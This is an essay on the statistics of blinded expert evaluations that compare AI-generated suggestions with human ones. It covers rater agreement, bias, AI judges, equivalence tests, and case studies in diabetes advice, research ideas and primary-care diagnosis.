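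If so, much of the agreement comes from differences between the eight statements rather than differences between the suggestions. Reviewers mostly gave high marks for "I understand this suggestion" and low marks for "This suggestion may contribute to bias", regardless of the suggestion. Judging by the published means and standard deviations, this pattern alone would produce a panel ICC of about 0.8, even if no reviewer could tell a good suggestion from a bad one. An ICC for usefulness alone would have been more informative.

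### A study of glucose advice

Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) report enough detail in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes* to show how low agreement and a clear result can occur together. Continuous glucose monitors record a person's glucose level day and night, and many patients struggle to interpret the readings. Six senior diabetes specialists in the UK wrote answers to 144 patient questions about 12 cases. A GPT-5.1-based system that could look up guidelines and patient leaflets answered the same questions.

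The six specialists then rated all 288 answers from 1 to 5 on six criteria, without being told whether the AI or a specialist had written them. Each answer received three ratings, none of them from its author. The AI's answers averaged 4.37 and the specialists' 3.58, a difference of 0.78 points (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.87).

| Criterion | ICC, one reviewer | ICC, mean of three | AI's lead in points |
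|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Guideline adherence | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Clarity | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Personalisation | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Actionability | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Empathy | 0.32 | 0.59 | 1.06 |
| Overall | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

These figures are low. According to the Spearman–Brown formula, each answer would need about 11 reviewers for the overall average to reach a reliability of 0.80, and about 42 for clinical accuracy. The figures aren't strictly comparable with Liu and colleagues' ICC, because Guo and colleagues measured absolute agreement, which is lower when one reviewer is stricter than another throughout. Liu and colleagues measured consistency, which isn't affected by such differences.

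The difference between the sources is still precise, because each source's mean is based on 432 ratings. Readers can't trust the score of a single answer, but random disagreement of this size is very unlikely to have produced a gap of 0.78.

The ICCs also depend on that gap, since an easy distinction between sources raises agreement. The published means and standard deviations suggest that the gap accounts for roughly three quarters of the overall ICC of 0.27. When Guo and colleagues calculated the ICC within each source, it was 0.15 for the AI's answers and 0.05 for the specialists'. The reviewers largely agreed that the AI's answers were better, but hardly agreed on how the specialists' answers compared with one another.

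The reviewers also guessed the source correctly in 80.7% of the ratings and answered "not sure" in another 7.8%. Most of them gave higher scores to answers they thought were the AI's. They may have done so because those answers were better or because they liked the AI's style, and the ICC would be the same in either case.

### How unreliable ratings shrink a difference

Random disagreement makes a real difference between sources look smaller than it is when researchers report it in standardised form. The *standardised difference* is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The gap itself doesn't change, because random errors push scores up as often as down. But the errors spread the scores out, which makes the standard deviation larger:

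observed standardised difference = true standardised difference × √reliability

Suppose the suggestions from each source differ in quality with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and the AI's are on average 0.4 points better. The true standardised difference is 0.50. If one reviewer with a reliability of 0.44 scores each suggestion, the standard deviation of the scores rises to about 1.2 points, and the measured standardised difference falls to 0.33. If five such reviewers score each suggestion and their scores are averaged, the measured difference is 0.45.

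This affects how many suggestions a study needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.50 at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 63 suggestions from each source if it could measure quality perfectly. It would need about 79 with five reviewers for each suggestion, and about 143 with one. The study with one reviewer would still use fewer total ratings (286 against 790), so if more suggestions are available, adding them is often a better use of reviewers' time than having more reviewers rate each one.

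A small study with unreliable ratings can therefore easily miss a real difference between an AI system and human experts.

Researchers can correct a standardised difference by dividing it by the square root of the within-source reliability. Reliability pooled across sources is too high when there is a gap between them, as in the glucose study, so using it would make the correction too small. The correction works only if the errors are random.

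### Random slips and a consistent bias

Suppose five reviewers accept or reject 40 AI suggestions and 40 human ones, and half of each set deserve to be accepted. In one panel, the reviewers make 20 careless mistakes in total, each on a different suggestion and spread evenly over good and bad suggestions from both sources. In a second panel, four reviewers judge every suggestion correctly and the fifth rejects every AI suggestion.

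| Panel | Observed agreement | Fleiss' kappa | AI suggestions, share of votes to accept | Human suggestions, share of votes to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 careless mistakes | 0.90 | 0.80 | 50% | 50% |
| One reviewer rejects all AI suggestions | 0.90 | 0.80 | 40% | 50% |

Both panels have 20 dissenting votes and the same kappa, but only the second reports a false advantage for human suggestions. Increasing the sample to 400 suggestions from each source would make careless mistakes matter even less, but the false gap would still be ten percentage points.

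Reidsma and Carletta demonstrated the same problem in data for training AI systems. They simulated 3,000 items with known correct labels, then corrupted the labels as a careless or biased person might. They trained a small neural network on 2,000 items to predict the labels and tested it on the other 1,000. They scored the test against both the corrupted labels, which are all a real project would have, and the correct ones.

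When the simulated mistakes were random, the network performed better than its test score showed, even at low kappas. The mistakes had no pattern for it to learn, and its correct answers were marked wrong when the test label was corrupted. When the simulated person overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and the test counted those answers as correct. This made the results look too good only below a kappa of about 0.55 if the items contained a very strong pattern to learn, but it could do so even above 0.8 if the pattern was weak. So no kappa is high enough for researchers to ignore systematic disagreement.

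Reidsma and Carletta's result concerns neural networks rather than panel averages, but they expect the distinction to matter for other uses of the data too. They suggest taking only the items on which two people disagree and testing whether their labels are still related. A relationship would show that the disagreement has a pattern. This test doesn't work for accept-or-reject decisions, because when two reviewers disagree, one's answer always determines the other's.

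For evaluations of suggestions, a simpler method is to calculate the gap between AI and human suggestions separately for each reviewer. In the second panel above, four reviewers would show no gap and the fifth would show a gap of 50 points. Researchers can also leave out one reviewer at a time and recalculate the result. They shouldn't automatically discard a reviewer whose results differ from the others', because that reviewer may have noticed a fault the others missed.

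### Agreement without correctness

Kappa compares reviewers with each other, not with the right answer. If all five reviewers in the example had rejected every AI suggestion, kappa would have risen to 1, whether or not the suggestions were good. People easily confuse agreement with correctness. For example, Craggs and McGee Wood (2005) note that the manual for a well-known scheme for labelling conversations describes kappa as a way to "assess labelling accuracy".

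Suppose half of the suggestions are good and length has nothing to do with quality. If every reviewer accepts any suggestion longer than 100 characters and rejects the rest, kappa is 1, but the panel is right half the time. Five reviewers who each judge suggestions correctly 80% of the time, and make their mistakes independently, have a kappa of 0.36, or "fair", but their majority verdict is right 94% of the time.

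This example is hypothetical, but researchers can test for such a shared preference. In the glucose study, the AI's answers averaged 211 words and the specialists' averaged 73. Guo and colleagues found that longer answers did not score significantly higher overall after adjusting for whether the AI or a specialist wrote them, so a shared preference for longer answers is probably not the main reason for the AI's higher scores.

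Agreement limits how accurate the reviewers can be. If each suggestion has one right verdict, at most three of the five votes can be correct when a panel splits three to two. In the first panel, at most 84% of all votes can be correct. The lower limit is too low to be useful, because only 16% of the votes would be correct if the majority were wrong every time.

In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff ranks agreement between independent people as better evidence than one person's consistency over time, but weaker than a match with a trusted standard. He recommends measuring agreement because such a standard rarely exists. Parts of a suggestion can still have one. For example, anyone can check whether a suggested drug exists, regardless of the panel's kappa.

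Krippendorff also warns that agreement comes out too high when researchers choose people who know each other or have an interest in the result, or let them settle doubts by discussion. In the glucose study, two of the researchers checked how well 24 of the AI's answers matched the documents it had retrieved, and their ICC was 0.88. Two members of one team are likely to read a scoring guide in the same way, which may explain part of the difference between their agreement and the specialists', but the specialists' task was also broader and harder.

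### Agreement with an automated judge

Papers increasingly report a kappa between a person and an AI judge, and often describe it in the same words as a kappa between people. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 480 chatbot responses from 0 to 3 for how well they warned that a correlation doesn't prove a cause. To check these scores, Okumura scored 50 of the responses without seeing the AI's ratings. The two agreed on 90% of them and never differed by more than one point. Okumura describes the kappa of 0.786 as "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, and as one line of evidence that the automated scoring is valid.

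This is decent evidence that the AI judge can stand in for Okumura on responses of this kind. Only one person took part, so the check doesn't show whether a second economist would give the same scores. With 50 responses, the true kappa could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.95. As Okumura acknowledges, all 50 came from one model under one of the study's two conditions. That model, Claude Opus 4.7, was also the judge, so the check can't show whether the judge scores its own responses more leniently than those of other models.

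A low correlation between an AI judge and human ratings would be just as hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree. Suppose one reviewer has a reliability of 0.44. A perfect judge, which always gave the average score a suggestion would get from very many reviewers, would still correlate at only about 0.66 (the square root of 0.44) with that reviewer's ratings, and at about 0.89 with the average of five such reviewers. It is therefore better to compare an AI judge with a panel's average and to report how well the panel's members agree.

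### When reviewers disagree for good reasons

The formulas above treat disagreement as error, an assumption some researchers reject. In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty called the idea that every item has one correct label a myth, and argued that disagreement can show that an item is ambiguous. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022), Barbara Plank similarly argued for keeping people's different answers instead of reducing them to one. On this view, a kappa of 0.44 may accurately describe a question with several reasonable answers.

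Guo and colleagues suggest that their low ICCs arose partly because the specialists differed in training, subspecialty, local practice and communication style, and in how they understood criteria such as empathy. For example, one doctor may think a good answer to a worried patient is short and calm, while another may want a full plan, without either being mistaken.

Specialists may also see different risks. Reviewers of the glucose answers could comment when they raised a safety concern. Of the 23 comments, 15 were about who qualifies for GLP-1 drugs, which are diabetes and weight-loss medicines that the National Health Service restricts by body mass index, and 13 of those 15 concerned the AI's answers. A reviewer who remembers the current rules will flag an answer that looks harmless to a colleague. If the claim is that the advice is safe to send to patients, one well-founded objection of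 this kind should outweigh two approvals, and averaging the ratings would hide it.

One of ChatGPT's suggestions for the Vanderbilt alerts was to exclude patients receiving radiation or chemotherapy. It averaged 4.5 for usefulness, but one expert commented that the exclusion should cover only chemotherapy. A second opinion from a cancer specialist would do more than a higher kappa to settle whether that expert was right.

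This defence applies to lasting differences between reviewers, but not to slips. Researchers can estimate how much each contributes by showing reviewers some of the same suggestions again after a few weeks. Suppose the reliability between different reviewers is 0.44, but each reviewer's second set of ratings matches their first with a reliability of 0.80. Then 20% of the variation in ratings comes from slips and 36% from lasting differences between reviewers. If reviewers disagree with their own earlier ratings as often as they disagree with each other, there are few lasting differences between them.

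A lasting difference between reviewers can still come from prejudice, since a reviewer who rejects every AI suggestion would do so again a month later. Researchers need to know the reviewers' reasons to distinguish prejudice from a different but reasonable judgement. In the glucose study, written explanations were optional, and only 23 of the 88 ratings with a safety concern included an explanation.

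The ICCs for individual criteria in that study also give some reason to doubt that reasonable differences of opinion were the main cause of disagreement. If they were, we would expect agreement to be lowest on empathy, which is largely a matter of taste, and higher on clinical accuracy, which more often has a right answer. Instead, the ICC was 0.32 for empathy and 0.09 for accuracy. This is partly because the AI's lead was larger for empathy, which raises the ICC. But the AI's lead in accuracy would by itself produce an ICC of about 0.1, so beyond preferring one source to the other, these specialists showed almost no agreement about which answers were more accurate.

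## From ratings to a claim about quality

Researchers who have collected blinded ratings usually want to say something about the suggestions themselves, for example that a chatbot's are as good as an expert's. The argument from the ratings to that claim has five premises:

1. The reviewers did not know the source of each suggestion.
2. The suggestions they saw fairly represent each source.
3. The reviewers represent the relevant experts.
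4. The difference between the sources is larger than variation among suggestions and reviewers would produce by chance.
5. The rating measures the quality that the claim is about.

Therefore, the machine's suggestions are as good as the human ones, or better.

Blinding supports only the first of the five premises, so even a perfectly blinded study can lead to a false conclusion. The fourth premise also supports only half of the conclusion. A clear difference can show that one source is better, but showing that it is "as good as" another requires a different kind of test.

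### A large evaluation of research ideas

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared an AI system's research ideas with those of experts. It is a good test case because Si and colleagues later checked their own result. All the ideas concerned prompting, which means changing what one asks a language model in order to get better answers. Forty-nine researchers in natural language processing (NLP) each wrote one idea on a topic they chose from a list of seven. They had ten days and received $300, plus $1,000 if reviewers rated their idea among the top five. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied 49 ideas on the same topics. Si also picked 49 by hand from the system's output to estimate how good its best ideas were.

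The experts and the AI system followed the same template, from a problem statement to a step-by-step experiment plan. A language model then rewrote every proposal in one style, and Si checked that the human proposals kept their content. In a small test, experts trying to tell the AI's ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than chance.

The 79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews and spent about half an hour on each. They rated their familiarity with the topic 3.7 out of 5 on average. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave the AI's ideas 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The hand-picked AI ideas scored 5.81 for novelty. The AI's ideas scored lower than the human ideas for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), but the difference was not significant.

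Agreement among the reviewers was low. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half sorted them the same way. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. By the same measure, reviewers of papers on language models at ICLR 2024 agreed 71.9% of the time, perhaps because they could see experimental results. As in the glucose study, averages can still be informative when individual scores are unreliable.

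### Which ideas the reviewers saw

The AI system selected its 49 ideas from a much larger set. It generated 4,000 short ideas for each topic, and about 200 remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates. It then ranked these in a tournament of paired comparisons, and the reviewers saw only the top few. Each human expert contributed one idea. In a survey afterwards, 37 of the 49 experts said they had thought of it on the spot. On average, the experts placed their idea in the top 43% of their own past ideas, so it was close to a typical one.

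Selection alone can give AI ideas a lead over human ideas. Suppose AI and human ideas are equally good on average, and quality within each group has a standard deviation of 1 point. If a perfect ranker picked the best seven of 200 AI ideas, they would average about 2.2 points more than a typical human idea. A weak ranker, whose scores correlated with quality at only 0.3, would still pick ideas that averaged about 0.65 points more.

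Anyone who wants research ideas can also generate thousands and keep the best, so it is fair to test the whole process, as long as the claim is also about the whole process. The study supports the claim that the top of a large pool of AI ideas looked more novel than an expert's typical idea. It does not support the same claim about the ideas a chatbot gives when asked once. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, a survey of evaluation methods, and recommend that such comparisons report how many ideas each side generated and how it selected them.

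Rating ideas one at a time can also hide how similar they are. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, reconstructed the earlier work behind 11,683 published papers, gave it to nine models, and asked each for a new idea. Depending on the model, 47% to 64% of the ideas started from a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the ideas in the papers. A reviewer who sees one such idea may rightly find it sound, but a laboratory that asked for 50 would get many of the same kind, and averaging the individual ratings would not reveal this. The similarity matters when someone claims that the system can replace a group of researchers, though not when they need only one good idea.

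### Who counts as a relevant expert

Most of Si and colleagues' reviewers were PhD students or postdocs, and 72 of the 79 had reviewed for a major AI conference or journal. They are a reasonable sample of the people who normally judge such proposals.

The reviewers may still be poor judges of novelty, because an idea looks new to anyone who hasn't read the paper that already contains it. In 80 of the 298 reviews, the reviewer linked to earlier work to show that an idea wasn't new. Other reviewers may have missed similar papers. These oversights would favour the AI if its ideas tended to resemble obscure work while human ideas resembled well-known work. The human ideas may have done so, since reviewers often described them as small changes to familiar techniques.

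One solution is to ask the people who know the relevant work best. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026) describes an evaluation that invited the researchers behind 121,640 recent preprints to judge AI ideas derived from their own papers, on the grounds that they are the best-informed and most motivated judges. They probably are the best informed, but they also have a stake in their papers and may welcome an idea that extends their work more readily than one that makes it obsolete. A mixed panel would help. Authors could judge whether an idea is new and technically possible, and researchers with no stake in the paper could judge whether it is worth pursuing.

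Which experts are relevant depends on the claim, as the dispute over human parity in translation showed. Si and colleagues had the right panel for testing the claim that conference reviewers would find the ideas novel. Testing whether the ideas are new would require a thorough literature search, which few reviewers can do in half an hour.

### Suggestions and reviewers are both samples

If five people rate the same poor suggestion, they will probably all give it low marks for the same reason. Their ratings are good evidence about that suggestion, but much weaker evidence about its source than ratings of five different suggestions would be. Ratings from the same reviewer are also related, for example through that person's strictness or dislike of long proposals. *Anonpsy* (2026), in which five psychiatrists judged three versions of each of ten cases, warns that the 150 results are not independent,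 because some cases are harder for everyone and some psychiatrists diagnose more readily than others.

A simple formula shows how both kinds of dependence limit what a study can conclude. Suppose k reviewers each rate m suggestions from both sources. Let S be the variance in quality among suggestions from one source, P the variance among reviewers in how much they prefer one source to the other, and E the variance of random slips. Then

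variance of the gap = 2S/m + P/k + 2E/(m × k)

Strictness doesn't appear in the variance, because a strict reviewer lowers both averages equally. Only more suggestions can reduce the first term, and only more reviewers can reduce the second. The table shows the standard error of the gap (the square root of the variance) for S = 0.64, P = 0.25 and E = 0.80.

| Suggestions from each source | Reviewers | Standard error of the gap |
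|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 0.32 |
| 300 | 5 | 0.24 |
| 30 | 50 | 0.22 |
| 300 | 50 | 0.10 |

Five reviewers rating 30 suggestions from each source produce 150 ratings per source. A researcher who treated these ratings as independent would calculate a standard error of about 0.14 instead of 0.32. A gap of 0.4 points would then look like strong evidence, at 2.8 standard errors, when it is only 1.2.

Si and colleagues dealt with this by analysing their data in three ways. They treated each review as a separate data point, then averaged the reviews of each idea, and finally calculated the difference between each reviewer's scores for AI and human ideas.

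| Unit of analysis | Size | AI's lead in novelty | AI's lead in excitement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | 109 AI, 119 human | 0.80 (p < 0.01) | 0.64 (p = 0.04) |
| Idea | 49 AI, 49 human | 0.76 (p = 0.03) | 0.62 (p = 0.08) |
| Reviewer | 70 | 0.94 (p < 0.01) | 0.73 (p = 0.01) |

The lead in novelty is significant in all three analyses, but the lead in excitement is not significant when the unit is the idea. None of the three accounts for all the dependence between ratings. The second does not account for one person reviewing several ideas, the third does not account for several people reviewing the same idea, and the first accounts for neither.

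A *mixed-effects model* estimates how much suggestions vary and how much reviewers vary, and accounts for both at once. *ScholarEval* (2025) used one instead of a t-test because each participant had supplied several ideas. Si and colleagues also fitted such models and reached the same conclusions.

Another method is to resample reviewers as well as suggestions. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested this on 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people. The researchers simulated a comparison between two models, one slightly worse than the other. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value was 0.019 when they ignored which person had given each rating and 0.045 when they kept each person's ratings together. In a set of social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20, some measures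 needed five times as many ratings to reach significance once the researchers accounted for the batches.

Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, used a mixed-effects model for the main analysis of the glucose study. The model allowed for difficult cases and strict reviewers, but it assumed that every reviewer had the same preference for the AI's answers, which amounts to setting P to zero in the formula above. If the six reviewers differed in how much they preferred the AI, the confidence interval for its lead should be wider. The same six people also wrote the human answers, so the study compares the AI only with them and not with diabetes specialists in general. Guo and colleagues acknowledge the small panel and don't claim that the system is ready for unsupervised use.

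A panel of five can provide evidence about how other reviewers would rate the two sources, but unanimity alone isn't enough. If each reviewer were equally likely to favour either source, all five would favour the same one 1 time in 16, or about 6% of the time, which is just above the usual 5% threshold. The size of each reviewer's gap between the sources provides more evidence. If all five gaps fell between 0.6 and 0.9 points, it would be reasonable to expect a similar gap from a sixth reviewer of the same kind. If they ranged from −0.5 to 2, the team could still report what these five people thought, which is a good result with a narrower meaning.

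### Showing that two sources are equally good

A study may find no significant difference between two sources because it is too small. For example, a study that asked two reviewers to compare four suggestions from a chatbot and physicians would be unlikely to find a significant difference, even if one source were better. Yet researchers often conclude from a non-significant result that two sources are equally good, as Microsoft's team did when it claimed human parity in translation.

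The feasibility scores in Si and colleagues' study show the problem. The researchers describe the AI and human ideas as comparable on every measure except novelty, but say the study was too small to settle whether the AI's ideas were less feasible. Judging by the published averages and standard deviations for the 49 ideas from each source, the 95% interval for the difference in feasibility runs from about 0.8 points worse for the AI to 0.3 points better. The AI's ideas could therefore have a disadvantage in feasibility as large as their advantage in novelty.

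An *equivalence test* starts from the assumption that two sources differ by enough to matter, and looks for evidence against it. Before collecting ratings, the researchers choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. Suppose they choose 0.5 points. They test whether the AI's lead is above −0.5 and, separately, whether it is below 0.5, each at the 5% level. If both tests succeed, they conclude that the sources are equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.5 and 0.5. A *non-inferiority test* uses only the lower limit, since it is acceptable for the AI to be much better.

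| 90% interval for the AI's lead | Excludes zero | Non-inferior | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 to 0.3 | No | No | No |
| −0.3 to 0.2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| −0.4 to −0.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| −0.2 to 0.9 | No | Yes | No |

The first two results would both count as "no significant difference", but only the second is evidence that the sources are about equally good. In the third, the AI is slightly worse, but by too little to matter.

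Liu and colleagues also tested for a difference (Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon), although they aimed to show non-inferiority, and they set no margin for the Vanderbilt alerts. The 0.8-point gap in usefulness would have failed any non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.8 or less.

Choosing a margin requires judgement, but anyone who claims that two sources are equally good already assumes that some differences are too small to matter. Stating a margin makes that assumption explicit. Researchers should base the margin on the decision at stake, such as how large a drop in usefulness would make a hospital stop asking for AI suggestions. They also have to fix it in advance, because nearly any result will pass if they can choose the margin afterwards.

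### Diagnoses and orders for 799 visits

*Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* (Streiffer, Press and colleagues, 2026) reports an equivalence test on a neural network from Penn Medicine, a US health system. The network learned from the records of about 509,000 visits by patients aged 65 or over to predict which diagnoses and orders (such as blood tests, scans and referrals) a clinician would record. The researchers made a second version by training the network further on visits to 25 clinicians whose colleagues had nominated them as skilled diagnosticians.

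Ten primary care clinicians received $1,000 each to review the charts of 80 randomly assigned visits. A data error removed one visit, leaving 799. For each visit, the clinician saw a list of diagnoses and orders from one of three sources: the general model, the further-trained model, or the record of what the treating clinician had decided. The reviewers didn't know which source they were seeing. They marked every item they disagreed with and added anything that was missing, and the researchers counted both as disagreements. The margin was one disagreement per visit.

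| | General model | Further-trained model | Treating clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 266 | 267 | 266 |
| Diagnoses: median disagreements | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnoses: extra disagreements per visit (90% interval) | 0.31 (0.09 to 0.53) | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.53) | – |
| Orders: median disagreements | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Orders: extra disagreements per visit (90% interval) | 1.3 (1.0 to 1.6) | 1.4 (1.2 to 1.7) | – |

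For diagnoses, both intervals lie inside the margin, so both models were equivalent to the treating clinicians by the study's standard. Both intervals also exclude zero, so the models drew slightly more disagreement than the clinicians, and a conventional test would have correctly shown that they were worse. For orders, neither model was equivalent, and the intervals suggest that each drew at least one extra disagreement per visit.

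The models listed a median of six or eight orders, against the treating clinicians' four, which gave reviewers more to disagree with. But the orders also failed when the researchers analysed the share of items in dispute, so longer lists can't be the only reason they failed. Streiffer and colleagues suggest that some disagreements were over the choice between equally suitable laboratory tests.

The result for diagnoses depends heavily on the margin. The median visit had only one disagreement, so a model could receive roughly twice as many disagreements as a clinician and still come close to passing. A simple count also gives a missed cancer the same weight as a debatable label for back pain. The paper describes the margin as set in advance, but the researchers didn't register or publish a protocol, so readers can't verify this.

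The kind of diagnosis matters too. Removing patients' earlier diagnoses from the data reduced the general model's ability to predict diagnoses much more than removing any other information did, so much of its success probably came from repeating known conditions, such as high blood pressure or diabetes. That is useful for keeping a complete record, but it is different from diagnosing a patient who has a new symptom.

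Streiffer and colleagues say that the review tested agreement with clinicians, not whether the diagnoses were right. The models learned to imitate clinicians, so they may also have learned to miss what clinicians miss, such as delirium or depression in older patients. If the reviewers miss the same conditions, they won't mark the omissions. Showing that the diagnoses are right would require an independent standard, such as a panel that knows what later happened to each patient.

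### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

The fifth premise is even harder to defend for research ideas, because reviewers have to guess how an experiment will turn out. In Si and colleagues' first study, the overall score correlated at 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but only 0.10 with feasibility. Reviewers seem to have rewarded ideas that would be interesting if they worked, and given little weight to whether anyone could carry them out.

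In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out some of the ideas. Each researcher chose preferred topics and then received a random idea without knowing its source. There were 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones. The researchers had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Each wrote a short paper and submitted the code. Another 58 experts, who also didn't know the sources, then wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

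| Rating (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Extra fall for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 | 1.35 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than those for the human ideas on all four ratings, taking the AI ideas from a clear lead to slightly behind. When Si and colleagues treated the 181 reviews as independent, the human ideas' final scores were significantly higher for excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. When they used the 43 ideas as the unit of analysis, no difference in final scores was significant. A claim about ideas in general requires the second analysis, so the study shows that the AI ideas lost their lead but not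 that the human ideas were better.

Chance probably explains part of the fall. In the first study, the AI ideas used in the follow-up had scored above the AI average for effectiveness (6.00 against about 5.5), while the human ideas had scored slightly below the human average (4.83 against 5.10). Scores that are high by luck tend to fall when new reviewers judge the same thing. But even if all the differences among ideas from the same source had been luck, this would explain only about 0.8 of the 1.83 points.

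Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the rest. The people who worked on AI ideas spent somewhat less time on them (94 hours against 113), but reviewers rated the two groups about equally for faithfulness to the original idea and for code quality. In six AI projects, the researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one to save time and money. Excluding these six projects didn't change the conclusions.

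The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. In the first study, many reviewers judged an idea assuming it would work. One wrote that a proposal would be worth publishing if its experiments showed significant improvements. In the second, reviewers could see whether the idea had worked, and they also noticed weak comparisons, unsuitable measures and high computing requirements.

So blind ratings of untested ideas measured how promising the ideas looked, which was a worse guide to the AI's ideas than to the human ones. Blinding couldn't have prevented this error, because it came from the proposals themselves rather than from a label. The error distorted the comparison in the same way an unequal label effect would. The human averages for novelty, excitement and effectiveness barely moved, but individual ideas' scores before and after the work were mostly only weakly related, so the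 stable averages don't show that reviewers could pick out the best human ideas.

Executed projects are still an imperfect standard. The second set of scores also came from reviewers, and a good idea can fail because it was tested badly. But these reviewers had seen the results, so their scores come much closer to measuring what people mean when they ask whether a research idea is good.

### Newer models

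The AI ideas in both studies came from a 2024 model, so the fall in their scores doesn't show what would happen to a current system's ideas. But a high rating given before anyone has tried an idea still needs checking, whichever model wrote it.

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each proposed 50 ideas and wrote the code to test them. Many of the ideas ran successfully, and the best of each model's 50 beat the starting solution. This shows that newer models can have ideas that work. But the best of 50 is weak evidence of how good a typical idea is, and the experiment included no human ideas for comparison.

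*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people but did not carry out the ideas. Eleven reviewers judged 96 proposals from six models and 96 research papers from 2026. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI proposals scored only 4 points below the papers for presentation (58 against 62) but about 20 points below them for expected success (50 against 71). This resembles the earlier pattern of ideas that look better than they are, except that these reviewers noticed the weakness in advance.

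There are three reasons to be cautious about this result. The reviewers labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated but only 39% of the human papers, so they could often tell the source, and their opinion of AI may have affected their scores. The human ideas came from finished papers, so they exclude ideas that researchers tried and abandoned. And several of the six models were the smaller, cheaper ones in their families. Zhong and colleagues also found large differences between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored higher than the human papers for soundness, presentation and contribution, but lower for expected success.

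*HindSight* (2026) proposes giving a system only older literature, then checking whether its ideas match influential papers that appeared later. This takes less work than carrying out every idea. By this measure, AI judges overvalued ideas that merely sounded novel. The method doesn't rely on reviewers guessing at results, but it gives a score of zero to any idea that nobody has published, including a good one that nobody else has thought of. It therefore can't replace an experiment in which people carry out untested ideas from a current system and from experts, and reviewers then compare the results.

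### Matching the claim to the design

Zhang and colleagues sort evaluations of automated research into five levels, from whether the output looks plausible to whether it makes a scientific contribution. None of the work they classify reaches the top level. Claims based on ratings of suggestions can be ordered in a similar way, by how much evidence they need.

| Claim | Design it requires | Example |
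|---|---|---|
| Some of the system's suggestions look useful to experts | Clear criteria, and ratings of every suggestion the system produced or a random sample | ChatGPT's suggestions in the study by Liu and colleagues |
| These reviewers preferred these AI suggestions to these human ones | Both sources under the same conditions, with blinding, a blinding check and random or balanced order | The glucose answers that Guo and colleagues tested, although reviewers often recognised the source |
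| Experts of this kind would rate the system's suggestions about as highly as human ones | The same, plus many suggestions and reviewers, an analysis that treats both as samples, and a margin fixed in advance | The diagnoses, but not the orders, that Streiffer and colleagues tested, with only ten reviewers |
| Experts of this kind would rate the system's suggestions higher than human ones | The same sampling and analysis, a stated selection process for each source, and an interval for the AI's lead that lies entirely above zero | The novelty ratings in the first study by Si and colleagues |
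| The system's suggestions are correct, or work better than human ones | An independent standard of correctness, or random assignment of people to carry out suggestions from both sources, followed by blinded assessment of the results | The follow-up by Si and colleagues, which found no lead for the AI |
| Using the system improves results in practice | A randomised trial in normal use, where users know what they would normally know and researchers measure the outcome that matters, such as patients' health or needless alerts | The ICLR feedback experiment, for the clarity of reviews |
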